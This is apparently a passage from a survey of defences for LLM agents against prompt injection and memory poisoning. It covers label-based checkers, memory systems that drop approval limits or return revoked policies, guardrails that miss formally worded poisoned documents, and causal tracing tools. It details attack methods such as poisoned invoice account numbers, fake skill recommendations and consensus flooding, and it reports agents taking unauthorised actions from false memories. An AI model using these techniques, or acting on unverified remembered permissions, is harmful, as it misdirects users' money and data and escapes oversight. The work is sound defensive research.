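Each value x has a label λ(x) = (C(x), I(x)), where C is its level of secrecy (confidentiality) and I its level of trust (integrity). When a result depends on two values with labels (c₁, i₁) and (c₂, i₂), SPA combines them as follows:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔_λ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔_C c₂, i₁ ⊓_I i₂)

The operation ⊔_C returns the more secret of two levels, and ⊓_I returns the less trusted. SPA puts trusted data at the top of its trust scale, the reverse of the T ⊑ U ordering, so the lower level is the cautious choice. If the two levels can't be ranked against each other, each operation returns the least restrictive level that is at least as restrictive as both.

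For a step s that uses the values x₁ to xₙ, the checker calculates:

λ_eff(s) = pc ⊔_λ λ(x₁) ⊔_λ … ⊔_λ λ(xₙ)

Here λ_eff is the step's effective label, and pc is the program-counter label, which covers the circumstances in which the step runs. The pc label starts as the label of the user's request. A tool call is allowed if its effective label is no more secret than the tool may receive and at least as trusted as the tool requires.

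Suppose the user's request is public and trusted, and the payment tool accepts private data but requires trusted input. The payment step then has this label:

(public, trusted) ⊔_λ (private, untrusted) = (private, untrusted)

The payment passes the secrecy check but fails the trust check, so SPA rejects the plan before anything runs. The checker doesn't look at the account number, so it would reject the payment even if the invoice were genuine. Louck's design would let a genuine payment through after confirmation by two trusted sources or a fresh approval, but SPA has no equivalent.

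Using the note therefore restricts only the value, not the rest of the session. If the user next asks the agent to pay another supplier and types the account number and amount, that plan passes because the planner never read the invoice. Under the four-rule policy, the same session would already be tainted.

The pc label tracks data that influences whether a step runs. Suppose the user asks the agent to email Sam "Please pay Acme today" if the invoice is overdue. The user supplied the message and the address, but an attacker who controls the invoice can decide whether the email goes out. SPA gives every step inside a branch the label of the data the branch depends on, so the email becomes untrusted too.

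Dongol shows how an attacker could use such a branch to steal data. A program uses a quarantined model to answer a question about private notes and an attacker's email, then sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so a check on the arguments passes, but the attacker still learns something about the notes. Costa and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover such indirect flows. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this gap, but Dongol did not model that mode.

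### Tests on AgentDojo and AgentDojo-MQ

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and on 949 combinations of a task and an attack. AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so they also built AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each task into two to five requests. For example, the user first asks about a networking event in the calendar, then asks for the invitees' email addresses. The agent keeps its stored results between requests, and the benchmark scores the task after the last request. The planner and the quarantined model both ran on GPT-5.4-nano.

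The completion rates below are for runs without an attack. "Reuse" is the share of opportunities in which the plan retrieved the right result from an earlier request.

| Set-up | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo-MQ: attack success | AgentDojo-MQ: tasks completed | AgentDojo-MQ: reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values hidden, no label checks | 0.4% | 53.0% | 0.3% | 62.5% | 95.4% |
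| Values hidden, label checks | 0.0% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Values visible, no label checks | Not tested | Not tested | 0.6% | 65.9% | 92.9% |

The 0.2% amounts to two runs. In both, the checker had rejected the plan, although the benchmark recorded a successful attack.

The reuse figures are good evidence that a planner can usually pick the right stored result from its description alone. However, they exclude cases where the earlier request stored nothing to retrieve. Counting those as failures lowers the reuse rates for hidden values to 80.1% without label checks and 73.4% with them. Reuse is much higher than task completion because a plan can retrieve the right result and still fail later.

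The attack figures are weaker evidence for the label checks than they seem, because only four of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without the checks. All four involved one banking task, in which the quarantined model read the attacker's text and its output became an argument to a sensitive tool. Three led to unauthorised transfers and one to a changed password. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a similar result for another system, CaMeL, which resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks with its policies switched off. In Costa and colleagues' tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and none against one that could only pass hidden values by name, again without policy checks.

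Most of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent call extra tools, and hiding the text from the planner is enough to stop them. The label checks are needed for attacks that change only an argument, as the Acme invoice does, but the benchmark contains few of these.

The results also do not show how much security comes from hiding stored values from the planner across requests. Letting the planner read them raised the number of successful attacks on AgentDojo-MQ from three to six out of 949. Girrens and Wang call this attack a weak test of the danger, because most of the injected instructions never turned into a later plan even when the planner could read them. They leave attacks designed for persistent memory to future work.

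### Where the lost tasks go

On AgentDojo, about 81% of runs reached execution without the label checks and about 37% with them. The checker rejected about 53%, usually because a plan passed untrusted output from one tool to another that required trusted input. Many ordinary tasks pass data this way, including paying a bill from an invoice or replying to an address found in an email.

Some of these rejections come from coarse rules. SPA sets one trust requirement for all of a tool's arguments, so one untrusted argument blocks the call. If the user typed Acme's real account number on Tuesday but the plan took the amount from the invoice, SPA would still block the payment. FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body, so it can send a summary of the invoice to the user's accountant. SPA would block that message if its email tool required trusted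 input. SPA also gives each stored result a single label, even if only one field came from an attacker. Girrens and Wang suggest separate labels for fields and separate trust requirements for arguments.

*Sightline* (2026) describes another way to reduce false alarms. It estimates which inputs flow into a tool call and drops the labels of the others. In a test on AgentDojo, a policy using these estimates let none of 34 attack calls through. The method could prevent a false alarm when a plan has picked up an irrelevant label, but it would not help with the account number, which does flow into the payment.

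Other tasks fail because the planner can't write the plan in advance. If the user asks the agent to complete everything on a to-do list, the planner has to read the list to know which tools it needs. Costa and colleagues classify about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks as depending on tool results in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, their planner that could only pass hidden values completed 38.1% of Slack tasks, while an ordinary planner completed 93.3%. SPA can complete some of these tasks using branches, loops and a quarantined model, but its planner has no way to inspect a value, even by tainting the session.

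*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* disputes the usual way of measuring such losses. Agents without these defences often have to ask a person before each consequential action, so their completion rates assume unlimited approvals, while the rates for protected agents assume none. The paper proposes reporting the share of tasks completed with at most k approvals. On this view, SPA's 29.0% is the rate for k = 0, and the 53.0% comes from an agent that would need a person to approve its risky steps. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, basic label tracking cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate. SPA could gain from this only if it asked for approval in cases where it now rejects a plan.

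The completion rates with label checks may be slightly too high. In five of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the starting state already satisfied the benchmark's test, so the agent passed without executing anything.

### Who writes the descriptions

The planner chooses stored results by their descriptions, so an attacker who could write a description would regain influence over the plan. SPA prevents this mainly by having the planner write the descriptions before any tool runs. For each step that produces a result, the planner records the step's purpose and what the result will represent. On Monday, the planner described the payment details before the agent opened the invoice, so nothing in the invoice could have affected the description.

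This makes SPA safer than a memory whose index summarises the stored content. *FlowState* (2026), a memory design for long tasks that isn't meant as a defence, also gives its model an index of identifiers and short summaries. If a model writes such a summary after reading an attacker's text, the summary can carry the attacker's instruction into the next plan.

SPA's description records only what the planner expected, so if Monday's search returned the wrong document, the description would still label it the Acme invoice. The planner also can't notice that the account number differs from last month's.

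Tools are a likelier route for untrusted text. The description of a stored result includes its format, which for an installed tool's output normally comes from the tool's provider. In SPA's standard mode, the planner also reads the names and descriptions of all installed tools. A malicious provider could place an instruction there, and the planner could repeat it in the notes that later planners read. SPA treats those notes as trusted, so it would treat the provider's text as trusted too. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that tool descriptions can influence the plan in this mode, but their attacks came through tool results, so their tests don't measure this risk.

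*Agent Skill Security* (2026) gives some idea of how easily descriptions can sway a planner. When attackers added fake recommendations to a skill's description, the planner chose the skill in 68 of the 149 cases where it reached the shortlist. Explicit commands worked in only 9 of 192 cases, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss the more effective attack. Strict length limits may not be enough either. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper of the same name, Willison (2025) doubts that even 30-character function names are safe, because a name can itself suggest a destructive command.

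SPA has a second mode that removes this route. A model first uses only the user's request to invent descriptions of the tools it would need. The planner works with these descriptions, and the software matches them to installed tools afterwards. But the matching failed in about three-quarters of runs. With label checks on, the agent completed only 6.7% of tasks on AgentDojo and 9.7% on AgentDojo-MQ.

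Neither mode protects against untrusted text in the user's own message, a weakness that Willison pointed out in the original two-model design. SPA treats everything in a request as trusted and shows earlier requests to later planners. If the user had pasted the text of Acme's invoice into Monday's message, Tuesday's planner could copy the account number into its plan. The number would be labeled as trusted because it came from a user request, so the payment would pass the check.

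## Permissions, revocations and past actions recorded in memory

Besides what the agent has read, its memory may hold statements such as "the user approved this supplier", "the one-reviewer rule no longer applies" or "I paid the June invoice". Security rules often depend on facts like these. If a rule allows the agent to pay only approved suppliers, a note about an approval can serve as a permission. This raises the question of whether reading that the user approved something counts as having the approval, much as the Acme note raised the question of whether reading it counts as reading the invoice.

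A note about an approval can be wrong even if only the user and the agent were involved, so a taint label isn't enough to establish whether the note is accurate.

### An approval that lost its limit

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay approved suppliers' bills every month. In June the user approves a £480 payment to Brightwell, a cleaning company, for that month's work. The agent pays, then writes "User approved Brightwell as a supplier" in its summary of the session. In July the user's accounting system lists a £2,150 bill from Brightwell that includes extra work the user never agreed to. The agent reads its note and starts the payment.

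The instruction came from the user, the note from a clean session and the bill from a trusted system, so the label is T ⊔ T ⊔ T = T. Das and colleagues' four-rule policy therefore allows the payment. Louck's monitor would also allow it, because neither the account number nor the amount derives from an untrusted entry. The approval was genuine, but it covered one amount for one month, and the agent had already used it.

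Summaries are prone to this kind of loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about what to leave alone far more often than instructions about what to build. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary left out the user's condition and recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this kind of omission from the better-known problem of a model overlooking a constraint in a long context. A more attentive model could avoid overlooking a constraint, but it couldn't notice one that the summary had left out.

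Besides losing limits, notes can give a claim more authority than its source had. Zhan and colleagues tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions on seven models, using claims the user had never endorsed, such as suggestions from the assistant. On average, the models kept 26.0% of these claims. They recorded about two-thirds of the kept claims with added authority, for instance as decisions by the user. Claims gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and model, without any attacker.

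### Permissions that change over time

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested whether memory stays accurate as permissions change. One model, the writer, turns a history of workplace messages into a memory. A second model, the executor, receives the memory and a request but never the history, and can carry out the request, ask for authorisation or decline. A hidden program replays the valid grants and withdrawals to determine what is allowed.

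Let S be the true state of the permissions, M the memory and a the requested action. A(S, a) is 1 if the permissions allow the action and 0 if they don't, and A_M(M, a) is the answer that the memory's records give. The memory contains false authority for the action when:

A(S, a) = 0 and A_M(M, a) = 1

The requests came in pairs that differed in one detail, such as the amount, so that only one of each pair was authorised. Purchasing had 36 pairs, cybersecurity 64 and finance 32. Seven models served as writers and two as executors. The executors made no mistakes when given a correct memory, so later errors could be traced to the memory.

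The executors carried out far more unauthorised requests when the writer updated the memory in steps than when it read the whole history at once. In each step, the writer received only the previous memory and the latest block of messages. With structured records, updating in steps raised the share of unauthorised requests carried out from 0.8% to 27.7%, averaged over the three fields. With free-text memories, the share rose from 1.3% to 14.9%. Updating in steps is closer to how Mem0 works, and an error made in one step carries over to the next.

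To confirm the cause, Cerruti and colleagues took 390 trials in which the memory contained false authority. The executor took the unauthorised action in 99.0% of them. When they replaced each memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the executor did so in one of the 390 trials. Even a more cautious executor would have had little reason to refuse in the original trials, since its memory appeared to show a valid permission.

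In purchasing and finance, most of the writer's errors came from treating a statement by someone without authority as a change to the permissions. In one case, an approver had capped a grant at $9,500. System messages then reported that a data migration had brought back the original figure of $18,000, and the writer reset the cap to $18,000. Cerruti and colleagues also generated purchasing histories that differed only in the number of such restatements. False authority appeared for 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four.

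Most of the cybersecurity failures occurred when a duty officer replaced the whole list of permissions. The writer produced an update that was too long or badly formed, and the memory software rejected it, so the old permissions stayed active. Labeling messages with their source could not have prevented this.

### When the agent reads its own log

Deployed agents usually log what they do, and later memories can draw on that log. After each request, Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history stating what the executor had decided, then had the writer update the memory before the next request. In a control, the writer updated the memory the same number of times, but from notices with no content.

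After three rounds, the memories contained 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control. In one case, the executor had declined to place a $5,700 order for a coffee service and asked for authorisation instead. The log recorded the request, and the writer turned it into an active permission for that buyer, supplier and amount.

The larger effect was on permitted work. Compared with the control, the share of legitimate requests that the executors carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower, while the share of unauthorised requests was 2.7 points higher. The shortfall in legitimate requests grew over the rounds, from 3.8 points after the first. In cybersecurity, the final memories held an average of 4.4 genuine active permissions, compared with 5.8 in the control, so the updates were also removing valid permissions. Cerruti and colleagues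 have not traced which log lines caused this. An instruction to record only what an authorised approver had granted cut invented permissions by 91% but did not restore the lost legitimate work.

### Attempts to repair the memory

Cerruti and colleagues tried several ways to make the structured, step-by-step memory more reliable. The rates below cover all three fields, weighted by the number of requests.

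| Method | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 93.1% |
| Keep only records whose cited sources all have authority | 7.3% | 53.2% |
| Have the writer extract changes and let ordinary code apply them | 9.3% | 68.6% |
| Instruct the writer to record only real grants | 15.0% | 89.1% |
| Rebuild the memory from the full history every three blocks | 4.9% | 95.2% |

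The first method, a provenance check, removed many valid permissions because their records also cited a colleague's message. In purchasing, the completion rate for legitimate requests fell from 96.2% to 12.8%. The check also let some false permissions through, because a record can cite the right person and still give the wrong limit, or leave out a later withdrawal, as the Brightwell note does.

The instruction helped in purchasing and finance, but in cybersecurity it nearly doubled the rate of unauthorised actions, from 10.5% to 20.4%, because more of the writer's updates failed. Rebuilding has the best results in the table, but it required up to three times as much input to the writer, and its benefit depends on timing. In a small purchasing test, 2.5% of unauthorised requests went through when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% went through when two ordinary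 updates followed the rebuild. In deployment, a rebuild can't be reliably timed to follow the last misleading message, because no one can know which message that will be.

These histories are synthetic and contain more traps than most offices' records do, so the rates don't show how often real agents lose track of permissions. The rates are better evidence of where the errors arise.

### Withdrawn rules that memory still returns

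Withdrawing a permission may have no effect even when the withdrawal is recorded correctly. Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it, so that it is possible to reconstruct what was true at a given time. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five such systems take this mark into account when an agent searches its memory. They stored pairs of policies, an old one that permitted a harmful action and a replacement that forbade it, and then asked an ordinary question on the subject.

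Graphiti returned the withdrawn policy every time and ranked it above the current one. Mem0 did the same, but only after the researchers switched off a filter that is on by default. Across nine models, agents using either memory system took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The memory system gave the agent the text of both policies without the mark identifying the withdrawn one, so the agent had no reliable way to tell which was in force. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%. Filtering out marked records before the agent read them reduced it to zero.

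However, the filter works only if withdrawn policies are marked, and often they aren't. Shen and colleagues supplied the policies as plain text and left each system to detect the contradiction. Across nine scenarios, Mem0, LangMem and cognee recorded no withdrawals, Graphiti recorded four, and Zep recorded six. Zep doesn't show the mark to the application, though.

A provenance check does not help here, because the withdrawn policy did come from the organisation. Shen and colleagues point out that Louck's design has the same gap, since withdrawing the permission does not change a memory's origin.

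In a further test on Graphiti, agents had decoy tools that appeared to read files, run commands and send data out. The results cover four scenarios, nine models and ten trials of each combination:

| Control | Where it acts | Runs with a dangerous tool call | Runs in which a secret leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62 of 360 | 9 |
| Filter on marked records | Before the agent reads | 8 of 360 | 0 |
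| Shen and colleagues' guard | Before the agent reads | 8 of 360 | 0 |
| Block on dangerous commands | At the tool call | 62 of 360 | 7 |

The guard withholds marked records. It also looks for pairs of facts that contradict each other and withholds the older one. This second check doesn't need a mark, but it is much less reliable. On Zep it caught only 4 of 14 withdrawn records, and on other systems it sometimes withheld current facts.

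Shen and colleagues conclude that the failure should be stopped when the agent reads from memory. Their evidence supports this for the controls they tried, but the block they used at the tool call was a weak version of that control. It checked for commands that are dangerous in general, refused one in only nine runs, and had no record of which permissions were in force. The study did not test a monitor with such a record, which could have refused the call even after the agent had read the old policy.

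The agents also left a journal of what they had done. In 42 of the 62 runs with a dangerous call, a second agent with access to the same memory repeated the action when asked an ordinary question. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the journal, although an unfiltered search could presumably also return the withdrawn policy. With the filter applied to the second agent's search, the action recurred in 13 of the 62 runs. This is the clearer measure of the journal's effect, because the filter removes withdrawn records and the journal was a new record that nobody had withdrawn.

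Adding a reviewer may not solve the problem. In another experiment, the reviewer was a second agent that searched the same memory as the first and had to say what the policy required, without being told what the first had decided. When the first agent had chosen the harmful action, the reviewer chose it too in 341 of 354 runs.

### A record the agent cannot write

All these failures have the same structure. The agent's memory is both its working notes and the only evidence of what it may do. The alternative is for the monitor to keep approvals and withdrawals in a record R of its own and check each tool call against that:

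allow the call only if A(R, a) = 1

The memory M does not appear in this condition. The agent can use its notes to decide what to propose, but a false permission in the notes can't make the monitor accept the proposal.

For Brightwell, the two accounts would differ as follows:

| | Agent's note | Monitor's record |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Brightwell | Brightwell, with its account number |
| Limit | Missing | £480 |
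| Period | Missing | June |
| Status | "Approved" | Used on 3 June |

When the agent tries to pay £2,150 in July, the monitor finds no approval that covers the call. It shows the user the new amount beside the old one and asks for approval. If the user approves, the monitor adds an entry for £2,150, and the agent's note can stay vague. If the user withdraws an approval, the monitor changes its entry once, and the change applies to every session from then on, whatever older notes and journals contain.

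The record must come from the approval itself, such as the user pressing a button in a window that the monitor controls. If a model reads the conversation and reports what the user approved, the old problem returns. In the third row of the repair table, the code that applied the changes reproduced the true permissions exactly when given the correct list, but the model that had to extract the changes missed nearly 3,000 of them.

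Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a more general reason to keep the record away from the agent. Suppose a company states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company, and the only evidence is the agent's log. A month in which someone approved every email and a month in which one email went out without approval could leave identical logs, so no method of checking the log can establish that the statement is true. Signing the log doesn't help, since the signatures would be valid in both months. A confirmation in the agent's chat window isn't enough either. Under a draft internet standard that Zhao cites, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from a separate server.

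Some systems already work this way within narrower limits. In *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), the monitor stores the permissions, how many uses of each remain, and which approvals have already been used. The agent can request tool calls but can't issue approvals or change the rules. Approvals last for only one task, so a version for long-term use would have to store them between sessions. In Jiang and colleagues' system, later sessions can read what the agent writes to memory, but those entries give the agent no new authority.

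### What the separation costs

Users often grant permission in passing, with a remark such as "just pay them whenever it's under £500". The agent can remember this at once, but the monitor can't use it until someone has turned it into a payee, a limit and an end date and the user has confirmed the result. This adds forms and interruptions, especially in the first weeks. Broader approvals reduce the interruptions. Zhao suggests letting a person approve a defined batch, such as several documents for one recipient, which a monitor can still check exactly. But an approval as broad as "Brightwell is fine" makes the monitor's record no better than the agent's note.

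The record also needs maintenance, and changes to it can have unexpected effects. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task with two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A. For each action, a monitor uses the first listed permission that fits. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover both files, deleting A uses it up and a later attempt to delete B fails. The agent could also now delete A twice. Their software checks whether tasks that worked before a change still work after it. In 51 test changes that they wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved those tasks and none of the 30 that didn't.

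If the monitor loses part of its record, it can't conclude that the user never gave an approval. The safe response is to ask the user again, which adds to their burden. Some conditions also don't fit into fields. A monitor can compare £2,150 with £480, but it can't easily check an instruction such as "use them only if the work was good last time".

Memory is still useful for conditions of that kind, and for much other information that doesn't grant permission. The agent knows from its note that Brightwell is the usual cleaning company, so it finds the right bill and asks the user a sensible question. The agent can also follow a remembered restriction without checking it. If a note wrongly states that the user wants no payments on Fridays, the usual result is a delay, whereas a false permission can lead to a payment that nobody authorised. An attacker could still plant false restrictions to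 obstruct the agent's work, so the agent should be able to tell the user which note it is following.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system that makes a similar division. It logs the agent's statement that a task is complete but never uses that statement to decide whether to stop. It can also display records it could not verify without letting them authorise an action, though its developers had tried this in only one demonstration run.

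When the monitor asks for approval, it should show the agent's recollection separately from the facts the monitor has checked. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proves that its gateway carries out an action only if a person has approved exactly that action, even when the agent is hostile. The proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted fields on the screen, not from the agent's explanation. If the agent's explanation for a £2,150 bill is "You approved this supplier in June", a busy user may well approve the payment on that basis.

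## Screening, tracing and removing tainted entries

A filter that checks the content of a memory entry is much easier to add than a system of labels, since it needs only the text. It also wouldn't reject a correct invoice just because it came by email, which matters because much of what people want an agent to remember comes from outside sources.

The simplest filters check one entry at a time. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries because the entries looked harmless on their own. For example, a note telling the agent to prioritize urgent-looking emails seems sensible, but it can lead the agent to put a phishing message first.

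### How A-MemGuard compares related memories

Wei and colleagues therefore judge a memory by the reasoning it leads to, compared with the reasoning that related memories lead to. Their system, A-MemGuard, works as follows:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the user's request.
2. Taking each memory separately, the model explains how it bears on the request. The software condenses each explanation into a chain of things and the relations between them.
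3. A scoring function measures how far each chain departs from the rest, and A-MemGuard drops any memory whose score is above a threshold.
4. A-MemGuard saves the rejected chain in a second store as a "lesson".
5. Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard compares its plan with the stored lessons. If it finds a similar one, the model must revise the plan with that lesson in its context.

Suppose the agent remembers three old Acme bills with the real account number and one new note with the attacker's, 12345678. Three chains lead to the real account and one leads to the attacker's, so A-MemGuard drops the new note. It doesn't need labels, and the old bills stay usable even though they also came by email.

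Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success rates by over 95%. They report a smaller reduction, of more than 60%, for attacks that enter memory through ordinary use and then reinforce themselves. The method depends on their assumption that most of the memory is harmless. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the store with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. A-MemGuard would then reject the correct memory and save it as a lesson, which could steer later plans away from the truth.

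The comparison also needs more than one record. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the check when there is only one, such as the first invoice from a new supplier, because a single record has no consensus to depart from. And if Acme really did change banks, the check would treat the correct new number as the outlier.

In a small test, Ahad and colleagues found that A-MemGuard blocked eight of ten legitimate regulatory documents and missed half of the attacks. They attribute this to validators tuned to obvious attack wording. Wei and colleagues describe A-MemGuard's comparison differently, so the result may not apply to the original design.

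### What content filters miss

Guardrails are ready-made classifiers that flag prompt injection or other harmful text. Xie and colleagues tested four open guardrails on their cross-session attacks, once in the session that introduced the attacker's text and again in the session where it reappeared. The guardrails detected 0.0–14.8% of attacks in the first session and 0.4–36.2% in the second. PIGuard did best both times, while Llama-Guard-3-8B fell from 3.7% to 0.4%. The two ranges cover different sets of cases, because the second includes only text that the agent had stored and later loaded. Xie and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, so it isn't clear how many harmless memories PIGuard would also have blocked.

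Formal wording can make detection harder still. Ahad and colleagues tested 70 documents written like compliance policies, of the kind they also used to test MP-IFC. They ran four classifiers when each document was uploaded, when the agents retrieved it and when the agents produced a report. AprielGuard, which its developers trained specifically on memory poisoning, and Granite Guardian flagged nothing at any stage. In the paper's results table, LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14% of the uploads, although according to the abstract all four classifiers detected nothing.

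To test whether the formal style was responsible, Ahad and colleagues reduced five of the documents to bare commands to include the forbidden field. WildGuard then blocked four of the five, and AprielGuard and Granite Guardian blocked one each. The sample is small, but the change is in the expected direction. Ten other documents also got past AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. A search for field names would not have caught them either, because they never named the forbidden field.

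### False statements and untrusted truths

An attacker can use false statements without including any instruction. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested such statements on Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in a long chat history. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer. In one exchange, the user asks how many Spotify playlists they have and the assistant replies that there are 15, when the true number is 20.

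These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory and reduced the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%. They repeated the wording of the questions, so the top search result for every question was one of these exchanges. Aegis, which screens each entry before storing it, rejected none of the 360.

The same screening did well on attacks that contain instructions. In its strongest configuration, it caught 83.2% of a set of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks. (The abstract pairs the 83.2% with a 1.5% false-alarm rate, but that rate comes from a configuration that ran without the language model and caught 62%.) Two widely used detectors wrongly flagged 42.8% of the same harmless sentences, so an agent using either of them would have trouble saving ordinary notes about security.

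Karunanidhi argues that better screening of this kind would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes a false number of playlists from the true one. A filter would already need the correct value to detect the error. The same is true of the account number on Acme's invoice. A-MemGuard partly avoids this problem by using other memories as evidence, but only if they cover the same fact and most of them are right.

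Aegis also uses labels when it retrieves memories. It ranks each entry by a weighted sum that includes the entry's similarity to the question and a trust score for its channel. Ordinary user conversations score 0.7 for trust and untrusted content scores 0. If w_t is the weight on trust and w_s the weight on similarity, a trusted entry stays ahead of an untrusted one, other things being equal, as long as the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than:

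0.7 × w_t / w_s

With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, this margin is 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of about 0.32, so the labels made almost no difference. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly with three different sets of memories:

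| Contents of the memory | No trust weight | Trust weight 0.15 | Trust weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted conversations and 360 false statements labelled untrusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, with about a fifth of the harmless material also labelled untrusted | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No false statements, but the true answers labelled untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

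The 70.0% figure overstates the benefit of excluding untrusted material, because the harmless untrusted material in that test never contained an answer. Excluding untrusted material therefore removed distractions as well as false statements. Labels mark only the channel an entry came through, so every label in the last row was correct, but no entry containing an answer survived the ranking, and the agent mostly said that it didn't know. An attacker could make genuine information impossible to retrieve by getting it to arrive through an untrusted channel.

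This is an extreme case, and Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional in practice, so an agent with 10% of its answers in untrusted entries would lose about 10% of its answers. It is still good evidence for the main argument for judging content, which is that rules based on origin can discard the only copy of something true. The argument applies less to rules that restrict actions. Under the four-rule policy, an agent can still read an untrusted note and tell the user what it contains.

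Karunanidhi proposes capping the untrusted share of retrieved entries, but has not tested this. The cap would have to be low, because Aegis retrieved 15 entries per question in these tests, and a cap of 20% would have let in all three false statements.

### Tracing an action back to its source

Since some false entries will get through, investigators also need a way to trace a harmful action back to its source. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after the event. It builds a graph of tool calls, each labelled with its session and the untrusted sources behind it. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the source labels with the entry. It saves the graph to disk at the end of each session and reloads it at the start of the next.

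For each sink call, NeuroTaint takes the untrusted sources that the graph connects to the call and looks for their content in the call's arguments. It runs four checks, from the cheapest to the most general:

- an exact match with a random marker that it had added to the source text
- a partial match of the characters
- similarity of meaning between the argument and the whole source
- similarity of meaning between the argument and each part of the source, in case the relevant passage is a small part of a long page

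In the Acme case, the account number in Friday's payment could match the one in Monday's invoice. If there is no match, a source may still have influenced the decision, for example by indicating which of two trusted accounts to use. NeuroTaint then gives a language model two versions of the history, one with the suspect source replaced by neutral text such as "No relevant information found." Without rerunning the agent, the model predicts whether it would still have made the same call in the second version. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports the source as a cause.

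Cai and colleagues tested this on TaintBench, their benchmark of 400 scenarios. In half of them, untrusted content reaches or influences a sink. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES that treats a path from a source tool to a sink tool as a sign of influence. Precision is the share of flagged scenarios that were real cases, recall is the share of real cases that were flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

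F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

FIDES is a weak standard of comparison here. A program that flagged every scenario would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than FIDES's F1. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to block actions that untrusted content might have influenced, so it was working as designed when it raised many of its "false alarms". It flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks in the benchmark.

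In the memory tests, NeuroTaint found 28 of the 30 cases where taint crossed from one session or agent to another, while FIDES found five. NeuroTaint's recall was lowest on Mem0, where it found seven of ten cases. NeuroTaint also raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output was on the same topic as an untrusted source but did not come from it. An investigator could therefore mistake a harmless email about Acme for the source of a tainted entry because it resembles the email that was.

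Ahad and colleagues test causes more directly, by rerunning the agents. Their method, Counterfactual Composition Testing, first repeats the task to confirm that the harm occurs in most runs. It then removes one memory entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task. It treats the first entry whose removal stops the harm as the cause.

The method identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attack scenarios, or 87.5%, and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. In a 25th attack scenario, the harm didn't recur, so there was nothing to trace. With only 14 harmless scenarios, even a method with a 15% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms about one time in ten. All three misses involved gpt-oss-20b and health records, where the model inferred identifiers from earlier reports, as it had in the tests of MP-IFC.

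Rerunning the agent with one entry removed at a time can miss the entry responsible if memory also holds a duplicate of it. The influence tests proposed for graded labels have the same limitation. Reruns also need simulated tools, because real ones could repeat a fraudulent payment.

### When investigators blame the model

Without such a test, investigators would naturally suspect the model. Ahad and colleagues applied three existing methods for explaining agent failures to 64 failures caused by a planted document. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous.

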